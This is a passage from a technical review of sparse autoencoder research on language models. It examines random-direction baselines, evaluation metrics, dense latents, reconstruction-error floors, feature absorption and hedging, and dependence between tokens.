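The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three runs. For each restricted version, it shows results from the better starting distribution. The frozen decoder did better with random directions drawn with the activations' covariance, and the other two versions did better with uniformly random directions.

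| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The probing test is the one from SAEBench that Liu and Han also ran on ICA. Here the classifier uses one or five latents, and guessing would score 0.5. The causal editing test measures whether changing latents can alter one fact without altering others. For example, an edit might change the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, while its answer for the language spoken there stays French.

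Descriptions of latents were also nearly as accurate for the soft-frozen SAE (a score of 0.88) as for the trained one (0.90) in a single run. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues say that the baselines match trained SAEs, but their claim combines the best results of different baselines. The frozen decoder comes closest on single-latent probing and the soft-frozen decoder on causal editing, but no baseline comes close on every measure. Across three model layers and two SAE types, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-latent probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. With only three runs each, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

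Learned directions improve reconstruction. With uniformly random directions, the frozen decoder explained 43% of the variance in Gemma, almost exactly what we would expect for arbitrary vectors. In Llama 3 8B, it explained 27%, compared with an expected value of about 30%. Fully trained SAEs explained 85% in Gemma and 81% in Llama. This improvement doesn't establish sparsity, because a dictionary can also explain more variance by favouring high-variance directions. Drawing random directions with the activations' covariance alone raised Gemma's figure from 43% to 57%. Adding a control, an SAE fully trained on Gaussian data with the same covariance, would strengthen the comparison.

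The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests, because its directions can still partly align with features. The constraint allows a direction made of 0.8 times the starting direction and 0.6 times a perpendicular feature direction, which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. The best match among 73,728 random directions would be about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues infer that this SAE can't align with features because a given feature has almost no chance of having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with any starting direction, but their calculation doesn't rule out partial alignment. The encoder can also learn the feature's direction exactly, so a soft-frozen latent could detect a real feature and write a noisy version of it.

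Tightening the limit to 0.95 still allows a cosine similarity of 0.31. At that limit, explained variance fell to 0.691 and causal editing to 0.681, while single-latent probing fell only to 0.637. The soft-frozen results therefore show that rough directions are often good enough for these tests. The fully frozen versions test more cleanly whether learned directions are needed.

### Weak metrics and absent features

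If an SAE with random directions passes a test, passing that test is poor evidence that an SAE has found real features. Such a result doesn't show that the features are absent. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

A weakness of single-latent probing is that it picks the best latent from tens of thousands, some of which are bound to correlate with any broad topic. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) built a dictionary without training, from the matrix that converts a model's final activations into word scores. On a probing test, this dictionary kept 92% to 100% of a trained SAE's accuracy above chance. Good probing scores therefore don't require sparse dictionary learning, although an arbitrary dictionary might not do as well, since this one came from the model's own weights, which aren't random.

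Other tests could miss real successes as easily as failures, even when the right answer is known. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audited several of them using artificial features, and Shi and colleagues summarise the results. In one test of whether SAEs separate concepts, a dictionary with the exact directions and strengths of 4,096 true features ranked below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. In a probing test, accuracy exceeded 0.99 for SAEs whose average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

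Shi and colleagues also note that the encoder, decoder or thresholds still learn in each frozen-SAE baseline, so the scores limit what we can infer about learned directions but don't show how an SAE would perform without any learning. They add that causal editing is informative only in the Gemma layer shown above, because trained and frozen SAEs all scored near 0.5 in the other two layers.

Makelov and colleagues used a more specific causal test, based on how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. They tested whether changing a few SAE latents could reproduce the effect of swapping in an activation from a different sentence. According to Shi and colleagues, SAEs with a frozen random decoder did markedly worse on this test than trained ones. Together with the chess results, this is evidence that SAEs learn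 directions the model uses, at least for some well-understood tasks. It doesn't show how much of an activation consists of such directions, or whether only a few are active at a time.

### Is most of activation space empty?

We can also test the assumption without fitting a dictionary, because it restricts where activations can lie. If there are eight features in three dimensions and exactly two are active at a time, every activation lies on one of the 28 planes defined by pairs of feature directions. In a residual stream with thousands of dimensions and about 100 active features, activations should lie near a collection of roughly 100-dimensional subspaces.

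The midpoint between two activations should therefore be unlike a normal activation. If each has 100 active features and they share none, the midpoint has 200, each at half its usual strength. In the earlier example with 16,384 independent features, the number of active features has a standard deviation of about 10, so 200 is ten standard deviations above the mean. Moving an activation a short distance in an arbitrary direction should also take it to a region where activations don't occur.

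If features are sparse, a linear probe along one feature's direction should also give only interference on most tokens, and a large value on the few tokens where the feature is active. In the same example, interference has a standard deviation of 0.22, compared with 1 for an active feature.

Probes often give noticeable scores on most tokens. The probe may combine several features, at least one of which is usually active. The property it was trained to detect may be present throughout the text, though this is hard to believe of, for example, deception in ordinary instructions. Or training may have led the probe to rely on correlated properties, which would also make it a mixture of features. Any of these explanations would make a smooth distribution of probe scores compatible with the assumption of sparse features, so the scores alone can't show whether the assumption is correct.

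Experiments that perturb activations are harder to reconcile with empty space. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Stefan Heimersheim (2024) took an activation from near the start of GPT-2 small, at the last position of a ten-token text. He gradually rotated it towards a random vector, keeping its length fixed, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, when 41% of the vector's squared length lay in the new direction. When he started from a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the predictions changed immediately.

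These plateaus are surprising if a perturbed activation is far outside the normal range, but Heimersheim had predicted them on the theory that networks in superposition need to correct errors. Interference adds small false values to inactive features, so later layers should filter out small values. They could remove a random perturbation in the same way, because it is spread thinly over thousands of features. In our example, a rotation of 40 degrees in a random direction would add noise with a standard deviation of 0.14 along each feature's direction, while an active feature would keep 77% of its strength. A threshold between the noise and the active feature could remove most of the noise.

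On this theory, a perturbation towards another real activation should have an effect sooner, because it concentrates the change in a few hundred features. Heimersheim found this, but became less confident after work with Lee suggested that the choice of random baseline might explain much of the difference. The baseline had already mattered in the original experiments, where directions drawn without regard to the activations' covariance affected the model much less than directions with the correct covariance. The Gaussian comparison for embeddings has the same problem.

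Plateaus also have explanations that don't involve sparse sums. This early in the network, an activation may mostly encode the current token. A plateau could then mean only that the model can still identify the token after a moderate disturbance, as it might if activations formed one cluster per word. Heimersheim himself cautioned that the results might show little more than that GPT-2 behaves strangely on unusual inputs. The plateaus do show that a large perturbation can leave predictions unchanged, so unchanged predictions are not evidence that an activation is normal.

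One could test for empty space directly by counting how many dictionary directions it takes to reconstruct real activations, midpoints between pairs of them, and Gaussian vectors with the same covariance, all to the same accuracy. If activations are sparse sums, the midpoints should need nearly twice as many directions as the real activations. But the count depends on the dictionary, so if they don't, it could mean either that the space isn't empty or that the dictionary is wrong.

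### A transformer without signs of superposition

*Superposition Is Not Necessary* (Yıldırım, 2026) applied SAEs to PatchTST, a transformer that forecasts quantities such as weather measurements and electricity use, and reported no clear sign of superposition. A single-layer version with a width of 16 to 128 performed about as well as the published three-layer model on several of the standard benchmarks, but the gaps were larger on others.

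Yıldırım trained SAEs on the MLP block's neurons, with between half and four times as many latents as neurons. If the neurons held many features in superposition, a larger dictionary should separate more of them and so preserve the forecasts better. But when SAE reconstructions replaced the real activations, the smallest and largest dictionaries differed by only 0.214% on average in their effect on forecasting error. Multiplying each of the ten most active latents by five also changed the forecasts very little.

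The result is plausible, since a model that uses few features doesn't have to represent them in shared dimensions, but it is a weaker test of superposition in general. The larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations more accurately, so they captured additional structure, even if the forecasts hardly depended on it. The study also has no positive control, such as the same procedure applied to a language model of similar size, so we don't know how large the effect would be if superposition were present. The result is also weak evidence against sparsity, since the SAEs with the most latents typically had fewer than ten active at a time. The neurons could represent a small number of sparse features without superposition.

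## Directions that are active most of the time

Some information is relevant to almost every token. For example, to predict full stops well, a model has to keep track of how far it is into the sentence. If it stores this position along one direction, the value along that direction should be informative on every token, so position would be a feature that is not sparse.

Such a feature also gains little from superposition, which works best for features that are rarely active together. A feature that is always active would interfere with every overlapping feature on every token, so we expect a model to keep that feature's direction almost perpendicular to the others.

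### Two latents for one line

Position can be above or below its average, but an SAE's latents can't be negative. Suppose the signal is $s\,v$, where $v$ is a direction of length one and $s$ is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The SAE could set its offset at $s=-1$ and use a single latent with an average activation of 1. Or it could set the offset at $s=0$ and use two latents, one along $v$ and the other along $-v$. Only one of the two is active at a time, with an average activation of 0.5, so the pair has a lower L1 penalty.

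JumpReLU and TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, but with a pair of latents, one for each sign of $s$, they can leave both off when $s$ is near zero. If $s$ is Gaussian with mean zero and both latents are off within half a standard deviation of zero, the SAE has one fewer active latent on 38% of tokens and loses only 3% of the signal's variance. Each latent is active on 31% of tokens, although the signal is present on all of them.

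In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on artificial features that each occupied several dimensions and varied in strength. The loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, probably one for positive values and one for negative values.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee such a tidy pair. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that infinitely many TopK SAEs can reconstruct a single line perfectly if they may use two latents at once. Take a direction $u$ perpendicular to $v$ and let

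$$d_\pm = \cos\theta\, v \pm \sin\theta\, u, \qquad s\,v = \frac{s}{2\cos\theta}\,(d_+ + d_-).$$

The $u$ components cancel. At $\theta = 80°$, both latents are almost perpendicular to the signal, and deleting one leaves an error whose squared length is 8.3 times the signal's. The same ambiguity affects the near-constant spike on sink tokens, which also lies along one line. We can therefore be more confident about the subspace a group of latents spans than about the individual latents.

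### Dense latents come from a particular subspace

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, repeatedly found the same dense latents in SAEs trained on GPT-2 small. The densest, active on about 40% of tokens, was stronger towards the end of the text, and the second densest, active on about 35%, was stronger towards the beginning. The ten densest latents often included opposed pairs. Gao and colleagues guessed that these pairs were optimisation failures, in which one latent cancels spurious activity in the other. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes latents that are active on over 90% of tokens and treats most of them as spurious.

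If dense latents are errors, we should train SAEs to avoid them. *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* proposes a penalty that discourages them. A commenter objected that these latents might be basis directions for a dense subspace. If so, splitting them into latents that activate less often could improve interpretability scores while making the dictionary less faithful to the model.

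In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. They found the subspace spanned by its dense latents, set the activations to zero in that subspace, and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents, but removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents had no such effect. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

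This rules out the idea that SAE training produces dense latents regardless of the data. It doesn't show that the model has dense features, because a subspace where many sparse features overlap could also produce dense latents. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of their dense latents are noisy mixtures of this kind. The control matched the number of latents but not their variance, so a better control would remove an equal share of variance.

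The researchers measured how strongly each latent was opposed by another. For each pair, they multiplied the cosine similarity of the encoder directions by that of the decoder directions, then took each latent's highest product. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9, almost always because both similarities were close to −1. The pattern also appeared in GPT-2 and in TopK SAEs. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop version of the study, also reports that paired latents are never active together, and that different random starting points give the same dense subspace but different latents within it.

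We would expect dense, roughly Gaussian signals with equal variance to produce a stable subspace with unstable latents because, as in ICA, the data can't determine the signals' axes. Optimisation failures would explain this pattern less well.

The number of dense latents depends partly on the SAE. With 512 active latents for GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, Gao and colleagues found many dense latents, perhaps because an SAE with that many active latents can reconstruct activations well by learning the directions of highest variance. In Gemma, Sun and colleagues found only one pair of latents that closely matched the first principal component, and changing L0 or the dictionary size made little difference.

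### What the dense latents respond to

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into classes using automatic tests.

| Class | Test | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation above 0.4 in magnitude with distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Sentence and paragraph: before layer 10; text: throughout |
| Context binding | More than 75% of changes under steering go the expected way | Middle layers |
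| Entropy regulation | More than 0.2 of the encoder's length lies in ten directions with little direct effect on word scores | Last layers |
| Initial letters | At least 90 of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens start with the same character | Last layer |
| Meaningful words | Predictable from whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb (AUC above 0.75) | Early layers |
| Principal component | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with the first component | One pair per layer |

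Some of these signals are dense because every token has a position, and because nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs make up a large share of text. The paragraph latents did not respond to line breaks added only for formatting, so they seem to track real paragraphs. In layer 25, a latent that promotes words beginning with R is active on 16% of tokens, compared with 0.6% for one that promotes words beginning with "br".

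The context-binding latents are the most surprising, because their meaning seems to change from text to text. In one text, one pair of these latents distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair distinguished healthcare from a press conference.

To test whether these directions affect the output, Sun and colleagues had Gemma continue texts of at least 400 tokens, with and without steering. They steered by removing the pair's subspace and then adding one latent's direction at twice its earlier strength in that text. A language model judged whether each continuation resembled passages where the first latent was active, passages where the second was active, or neither clearly. When steering changed the judgement, the change was as expected 81.5% of the time for one pair in layer 13 and 76.5% for one in layer 12, compared with about 50% by chance.

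For the 11 best pairs, between 2% and 5% of judgements were "unclear" when the example passages came from the same text, compared with 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. This fits the idea that the direction marks whatever topic is currently active. The second result is weaker evidence than the first, because a continuation about a casino will rarely resemble passages about healthcare, even if the direction has a fixed abstract meaning. If the interpretation is right, the direction is linear in the activation but doesn't stand for one fixed property.

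The entropy latents affect predictions indirectly. Certain directions have almost no effect when the final activation is multiplied by the matrix that produces word scores, but a large component along them still makes the last normalisation step shrink everything else. If this halves the scores of two candidate words from 4 and 0 to 2 and 0, the probability of the first word falls from 98% to 88%, which raises the entropy, or uncertainty, of the prediction.

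Only 0.4% of layer 25's latents pass the entropy test in the table, but three quarters of those are dense. Sun and colleagues removed the variation along the directions of such latents over 10,000 tokens and measured the change in entropy, using 50 random latents for comparison. Some had a much larger effect than the random latents, while others had almost none. Removing the strongest pair lowered entropy, as the mechanism predicts, and the effect shrank substantially when they held the normalisation factor fixed.

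In layer 25, the entropy class makes up 40% of the dense latents and the initial-letter class 20%. Across all layers, Sun and colleagues explain less than half of the dense latents, and their tests are fairly lenient. A rank correlation of 0.4 accounts for 16% of the variance in ranks, and 0.2 of a vector's length is only 4% of its squared length. A label therefore often describes a small part of what makes a latent active.

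### The error that a linear map can predict

An SAE captures some dense signals as latents, but dense structure could also remain in the part of the activation it fails to reconstruct, which researchers call "dark matter". Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this error in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They excluded the first 200 tokens of each text because activations become harder to reconstruct as the context grows. They then tried to predict the error from the original activation with a linear map.

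On held-out tokens, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vector, averaged over coordinates. Shi and colleagues point out that this average isn't the share of the total error variance, because coordinates differ in variance. A linear prediction explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. Engels and colleagues conclude that SAEs mostly fail to learn some large linear subspaces.

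Some of this predictability would arise without any such subspace. Suppose an SAE misses a share $F$ of the activations' squared length, and its error is perpendicular to its reconstruction, as in a least-squares fit. Then scaling the activation $x$ by $F$ already explains a share $F$ of the error. For an SAE that misses 25%, that share would be 25% even on Gaussian noise. The upper part of the reported range is well above that. The predicted errors also had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the activations, so the map did more than shrink the activations.

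The same caution applies to the activations themselves. A linear map predicted their squared length almost perfectly, and Engels and colleagues took this as support for the linear view, because perpendicular features with fixed strengths would make the prediction perfect. But their derivation doesn't require sparsity, since it holds however often the features are active. The squared length of Gaussian vectors with a large common mean can be nearly as predictable. If their average cosine similarity is 0.8 and their variance is equal in all directions, a linear map explains 89% of the variance in squared length.

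Engels and colleagues then split the error into the linearly predictable part and the remainder. In the middle layers, the predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew at a fixed L0, while the remainder stayed roughly constant. They also trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on the predictable part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the one trained on the remainder, and its latents were about five percentage points easier to interpret. These differences are modest, and without a Gaussian control we don't know whether either SAE found sparse structure.

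They explain the pattern with a sparse-plus-dense model,

$$x = \sum_i a_i f_i + \mathrm{Dense}(x),$$

where the dense component doesn't lie in any low-dimensional subspace. The SAE's error then has three sources: features it hasn't learned, the dense component, and mistakes the SAE itself introduces. They suggest that the predictable part contains mostly the first two, and the remainder mostly the SAE's own mistakes. In simulations built from SAE reconstructions plus Gaussian noise, their estimates of the dense component and of the SAE's mistakes had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the noise they had added. But the method failed on sums of random directions, so it depends on how real features are arranged.

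Some of the predictable error probably comes from unlearned features. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs only on medical text, and these explained up to 20% more variance than SAEs trained on general text. We would expect this if general SAEs lack room for rare medical features. But narrower data may also be easier to reconstruct for other reasons, such as having fewer directions of large variance.

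### Scaling on Gaussian data

Another way to look for a dense component is to make the dictionary larger and see how quickly the error falls. If error is proportional to $N^{-\beta}$, where $N$ is the number of latents, a larger $\beta$ means extra latents reduce the error more. Shi and colleagues cite a comparison by Gao and colleagues, who found a $\beta$ of about 0.26 for GPT-2 small and 0.04 for Gaussian data with the same 768 dimensions.

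| Data | Error after doubling the latents | Increase in latents needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, −0.26 | 84% of previous | 14 times |
| Gaussian, −0.04 | 97% of previous | 34 million times |

Adding latents helps little on Gaussian data because no particular set of directions recurs, so the extra latents only cover the space more finely. GPT-2's activations clearly have more structure than this Gaussian, but that structure isn't necessarily sparse features. As in the earlier test on token embeddings, unequal variance alone could make the real data easier to reconstruct.

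A counting argument shows roughly how much this matters. With $k$ latents active, a dictionary of $N$ latents offers about $N^k/k!$ subspaces of dimension $k$. A random unit vector in $n$ dimensions lies within a small squared distance $D$ of any given subspace with probability proportional to $D^{(n-k)/2}$. The best possible error on Gaussian data with equal variances therefore falls roughly as $N^{-2k/(n-k)}$. With $k = 32$, as in the Gaussian experiment, this exponent is −0.09 for 768 dimensions, and the SAEs' exponent was about half of that limit. For 280 dimensions, the limit is −0.26, which matches the exponent for GPT-2. A fairer control would use Gaussian data with GPT-2's covariance.

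Gao and colleagues also found that a formula fit their curves much better with a constant added, which suggests that some error would remain however large the dictionary became. In their formula for GPT-4, this floor is 20% of the variance with 32 active latents and 18% with 128. Shi and colleagues quote a fit by Engels and colleagues that has a floor of 18.6% for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. That floor would make up 60% of the error at 16,384 latents and 85% at a million.

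Gao and colleagues suggest that unstructured noise in the activations could explain the floor. With an exponent of −0.04, the error from a Gaussian component would fall by only 15% as the dictionary grew from 16,384 latents to a million, so it would look almost constant on a graph. But the floor is an extrapolation, and there are other explanations:

- Rare features can make the error fall slowly. If the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, Michaud and colleagues show that error falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. One of their speculative estimates of $\alpha$ is between 0.07 and 0.34, so slow scaling is possible even if every feature is sparse.
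- A curved feature can absorb many latents. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a single such feature left an SAE with 100 million latents able to find only 3 million features. They doubt that this is typical, because features that vary in strength needed few latents in their experiments.
- The SAE may fit badly. Korznikov and colleagues saw three types of SAE leave a third of the variance unexplained on artificial data with no dense component. A stronger encoder reduced the total error of Engels and colleagues' SAEs by only 3% to 5%, but it used the same dictionary and so couldn't correct badly learned directions.

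### A failed assumption or a separate dense part?

The position and entropy latents are very hard to reconcile with the strict form of the sparse-feature assumption, in which every feature is usually off. Their directions still add linearly to the activation, so they conflict only with the sparsity part of the assumption. How much this matters depends mainly on how many dimensions the dense signals occupy.

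In layer 25, the 21 dense initial-letter latents make up 20% of all dense latents, so there are about 105 dense latents in total. Together these span at most 105 of the model's 2,304 dimensions, and fewer if most form opposed pairs. A subspace of this size would be easy to model separately, using a few directions whose coefficients can always be nonzero and have either sign, plus a sparse dictionary for the rest. Engels and colleagues suggest adding such a dense channel to SAEs.

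A dense component spread over thousands of dimensions raises a different problem, because sparsity suppresses it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses this effect with a simple model. For a Gaussian component with total variance 1 and a threshold of 0.1 in each direction, 75% of the coordinates exceed the threshold in magnitude when the component is spread over 10 dimensions. When it is spread over 1,000 dimensions, only 0.2% do, so nearly all of the component ends up in the error even though its total variance is the same.

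Dense latents and the error floor are therefore evidence about different amounts of dense structure. An SAE can learn a few dense directions by keeping some latents active on most tokens. But with an L0 of 60, it can't keep 100 dense directions active at once, let alone represent a dense component with thousands of dimensions, so much of that structure would remain in the reconstruction error.

Adding a dense channel and gradually widening it would help distinguish these cases. If the 18.6% floor in Gemma 2 9B came from noise spread evenly over its 3,584 dimensions, a 100-dimensional channel would capture only 2.8% of that noise and lower the floor by about half a percentage point. If the floor came from 100 dense directions, the same channel could remove it. SAEs with an equivalent increase in L0 should serve as a control, since any added capacity will reduce the error somewhat.

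We also need to know how much the dense component affects the model's predictions, because variance is a poor guide to this. Shi and colleagues describe two experiments that show why. In one, by Braun and colleagues, the direction of highest variance had no effect on a model's behaviour after the first position, yet an ordinary SAE used 593 latents for it. In the other, Gurnee and colleagues split concept vectors into a sparse component, with only 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the sparse component for that of another concept put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

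What an SAE fails to reconstruct affects the model's loss. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a 16-million-latent SAE, its loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute. Engels and colleagues found that both parts of the error raised the loss roughly in proportion to their size. But neither experiment separates a dense component from rare features that the SAE hasn't learned. To do that, one could fit the dense channel and the sparse dictionary together, replace each in turn with its average, and compare the increase in loss per unit of variance removed. If the dense channel captured little of the missing variance and a broad, unstructured remainder still had a large effect on the loss, sparse features would be an incomplete description of what the model uses.

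## Dependence between features and between tokens

Features can be rare and still occur together. If two features with perpendicular directions are each active on 1% of tokens, they contribute 0.02 to L0 whether they are independent or always appear together. The kurtosis along each direction is also the same. But an SAE may learn different directions in the two cases.

### When one feature implies another

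An SAE that minimises its loss will merge two features that are always on together, as we saw at the start. A more common kind of dependence is a hierarchy, in which a child feature is active only if its parent is. For example, a feature for the word "short" would be the child of a feature for words that start with S, which is also active on many other words. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested an artificial version in which the parent was active on 25% of data points and the child on 5%, always with the parent. The two features had perpendicular directions and a strength of 1 when active.

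An SAE can reconstruct these data perfectly with one latent per feature, or with one latent for the parent alone and another, along the diagonal, for parent and child together. In the second case, the encoder has to switch the parent's latent off when the child is present, which it can do by subtracting the child's direction. The table compares the L1 penalties of the two solutions, before multiplying by $\lambda$.

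| Dictionary | Parent alone (20%) | Parent and child (5%) | Average penalty | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per feature | 1 | 2 | 0.300 | 0.30 |
| Parent alone, and both together | 1 | 1.41 | 0.271 | 0.25 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations exactly, so the second has a lower loss for any $\lambda > 0$. Consistent with this, the trained SAEs recovered the true directions when the features were independent. With the hierarchy, the child's latent partly took over representing the parent feature, which is called absorption. A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty to reduce, but absorption still frees one of its $K$ active latents to represent something else.

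They found a clear case in a public SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One latent seems to detect words that start with S, but it doesn't activate on "short". A latent for that specific word activates instead. The "short" latent is only about a fifth as similar to a linear probe for the letter S as the first latent is, but it activates about five times as strongly on "short", so it contributes a similar amount along the probe's direction. Deleting the "short" latent badly disrupted the model's ability to spell the word's first letter, but had no significant effect once they had removed the latent's component along the probe's direction.

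Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more frequent in wider and sparser SAEs. They expect their measure to underestimate absorption, because it counts only cases in which the main latents are completely inactive and a single other latent clearly takes over. But spelling is an extreme case, since a word completely determines its first letter, so we can't infer from the measured rates how often absorption affects features that are only loosely related.

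Even if the same two features were independent, an SAE with a spare latent might learn a "red triangle" latent in addition to "red" and "triangle". Adding this third latent would lower the average penalty from 0.300 to 0.293.

### SAEs with too few latents

Absorption requires enough latents for both features. With only one latent for the two, the best choice is a mixture of them, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call hedging in *Feature Hedging*. Suppose an SAE has one latent for a parent and child, and the parent occurs alone on 30% of tokens and with the child on 10%. If the latent points exactly along the parent, the average squared error is 0.10, because the reconstruction always misses the child. Tilting the latent 17 degrees towards the child reduces the error to 0.07.

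In this case, the reconstruction error causes the mixing, and adding an L1 penalty did not move the minimum in the loss curves. Negatively correlated features also mix, but with a negative sign.

To look for hedging in language models, they added 64 latents to a trained SAE, then trained the original and enlarged SAEs on the same additional text. They measured how much the additional latents had moved the old decoder directions along the new ones, and subtracted the movement along 64 random directions. In Gemma 2 2B, the difference was much higher for SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but was still above zero at the largest width, 65,536. For example, a new latent for style sheets in web pages took its largest component from an old latent for the HTML attribute "rel", which pages use to link to style sheets and other files.

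Random directions are a lenient baseline because trained directions probably concentrate where activations vary most, so they would overlap more than random ones even without hedging. Measuring the movement along 64 of the SAE's existing latents would be a fairer comparison.

Widening an SAE reduces hedging but increases absorption. Matryoshka SAEs, whose first few latents must reconstruct the activation without the rest, have less absorption but more hedging, because those first latents form a narrow SAE. *Feature Hedging* proposes giving the narrower levels less weight in the loss. An intermediate weighting improved several benchmark scores but didn't eliminate either problem.

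### Why co-occurrence between latents can mislead

Absorption makes it unreliable to measure dependence by counting how often two latents are active together and comparing that with the product of their separate rates. The two studies measure the consequences of dependence instead. In the example above, the parent and child features are both active on 5% of tokens, four times the 1.25% we would expect if they were independent. After absorption, the parent's latent is active on 20% of tokens and the child's on 5%, and they are never active together. Someone who looked only at the latents would conclude that the features exclude each other, even though the parent feature is active whenever the child feature is.

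Co-occurrence rates for latents can't establish that features are independent. It would be safer to count how often properties that people have already labelled in the text occur together, and then check whether the latents show the same dependence.

### A prior over whole texts

SAEs also assume that tokens are independent, as Lubana and colleagues prove. The reason is that, for a text of $T$ tokens, the SAE adds up a penalty $R(z_t)$ on each token's latents $z_t$. If we read this sum as the negative logarithm of a prior, as before, we get

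$$P(z_1,\dots,z_T) \propto \exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(z_t)\Big) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda R(z_t)}.$$

The probability is a product of the same function evaluated at each token, so the tokens are independent and identically distributed under the prior. The same holds for a TopK SAE, whose limit on active latents applies separately to each token. BatchTopK lets one token use more latents if others use fewer, but in a large batch this creates almost no dependence between any two tokens.

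Under the prior, the expected number of active features is therefore the same on the tenth token as on the thousandth. This seems unlikely for language, because later tokens have more context to represent.

### How activations change with position

To test this, Lubana and colleagues measured activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B at different positions in a text. They scaled each activation to length one and computed an intrinsic dimension,

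$$d_t = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\big[(x_t \cdot x'_t)^2\big]},$$

where $x_t$ and $x'_t$ are activations at position $t$ in two different texts. If activations spread their squared length evenly over $k$ perpendicular directions, $d_t$ equals $k$. It rose steadily with position in both models. When they shuffled the tokens within each text, it stayed nearly constant.

They conclude that later activations contain more concepts, but $d_t$ doesn't count the features active on one token. If every token had exactly one of $k$ equally common features with perpendicular directions, $d_t$ would be $k$ even though L0 was 1. The increase in $d_t$ could therefore mean that texts differ more from each other at later positions. It could also mean that a component common to all texts shrinks, because the formula doesn't subtract the mean. An average cosine similarity of 0.5 between texts limits $d_t$ to 4,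 while one of 0.1 allows up to 100. Either change would violate the assumption of identical distributions without showing that activations become less sparse.

They also measured the cosine similarity between each token's activation and the activations of tokens 5 to 20 positions earlier. In a stationary process, this similarity depends only on the distance between the tokens. They built a stationary surrogate for comparison by replacing each similarity with the average for its distance. The real similarities varied noticeably with position, which is evidence against stationarity. Because the surrogate keeps the average similarity at each distance, this comparison doesn't test whether tokens are independent.

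Their most striking number does concern dependence. A weighted sum of the activations of the previous 500 tokens can reproduce up to 80% of the variance of the current token's activation. They plot this against a baseline, and the choice of baseline matters a great deal because 500 vectors span a large part of the space that activations use. If token activations were independent Gaussian draws in 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma 2 2B, with the $k$-th covariance eigenvalue proportional to $1/k$, the previous 500 tokens would still explain about 69% of the variance. With eigenvalues proportional to $k^{-1.5}$, they would explain about 96%.

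The 80% is therefore weak evidence of dependence unless we know how much 500 tokens from other texts would explain. A predictor restricted to a weighted average of the codes for earlier tokens gives better evidence. It explained 29% to 40% of the variance, depending on the kind of text. However, it could use the current token to choose the weights, so it was not predicting from earlier tokens alone.

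### Too few latents for the local shape

Limiting how many latents can be active at once can also break up continuous structure. Suppose activations fill a disc in a plane, and an SAE may use only one latent at a time. With a zero offset, each latent can reconstruct only points along one ray from the centre. With eight evenly spaced latents, the average squared error is 5% of the activations' squared length, but points just either side of a boundary between two latents share no active latent, however close together they are.

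Lubana and colleagues prove that if activations near a point form a smooth $m$-dimensional surface, an SAE that uses only $K < m$ latents per activation can't reconstruct them all well with the same latents. Any fixed set of $K$ latents produces a flat region with at most $K$ dimensions, which can't cover an $m$-dimensional surface. To reconstruct the activations well, the SAE must therefore use different latents for some neighbouring points.

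This proof applies to neighbours in activation space, which may not be neighbours in the text. It also depends on the local dimension $m$, whereas the intrinsic dimension $d_t$ describes activations from many texts at once. The rising values of $d_t$ therefore don't show that $m$ exceeds the $K$ of a typical SAE.

### A predictable part and a new part

The same study proposes an alternative called Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation in two:

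$$x_t \approx D z_{p,t} + D z_{n,t}.$$

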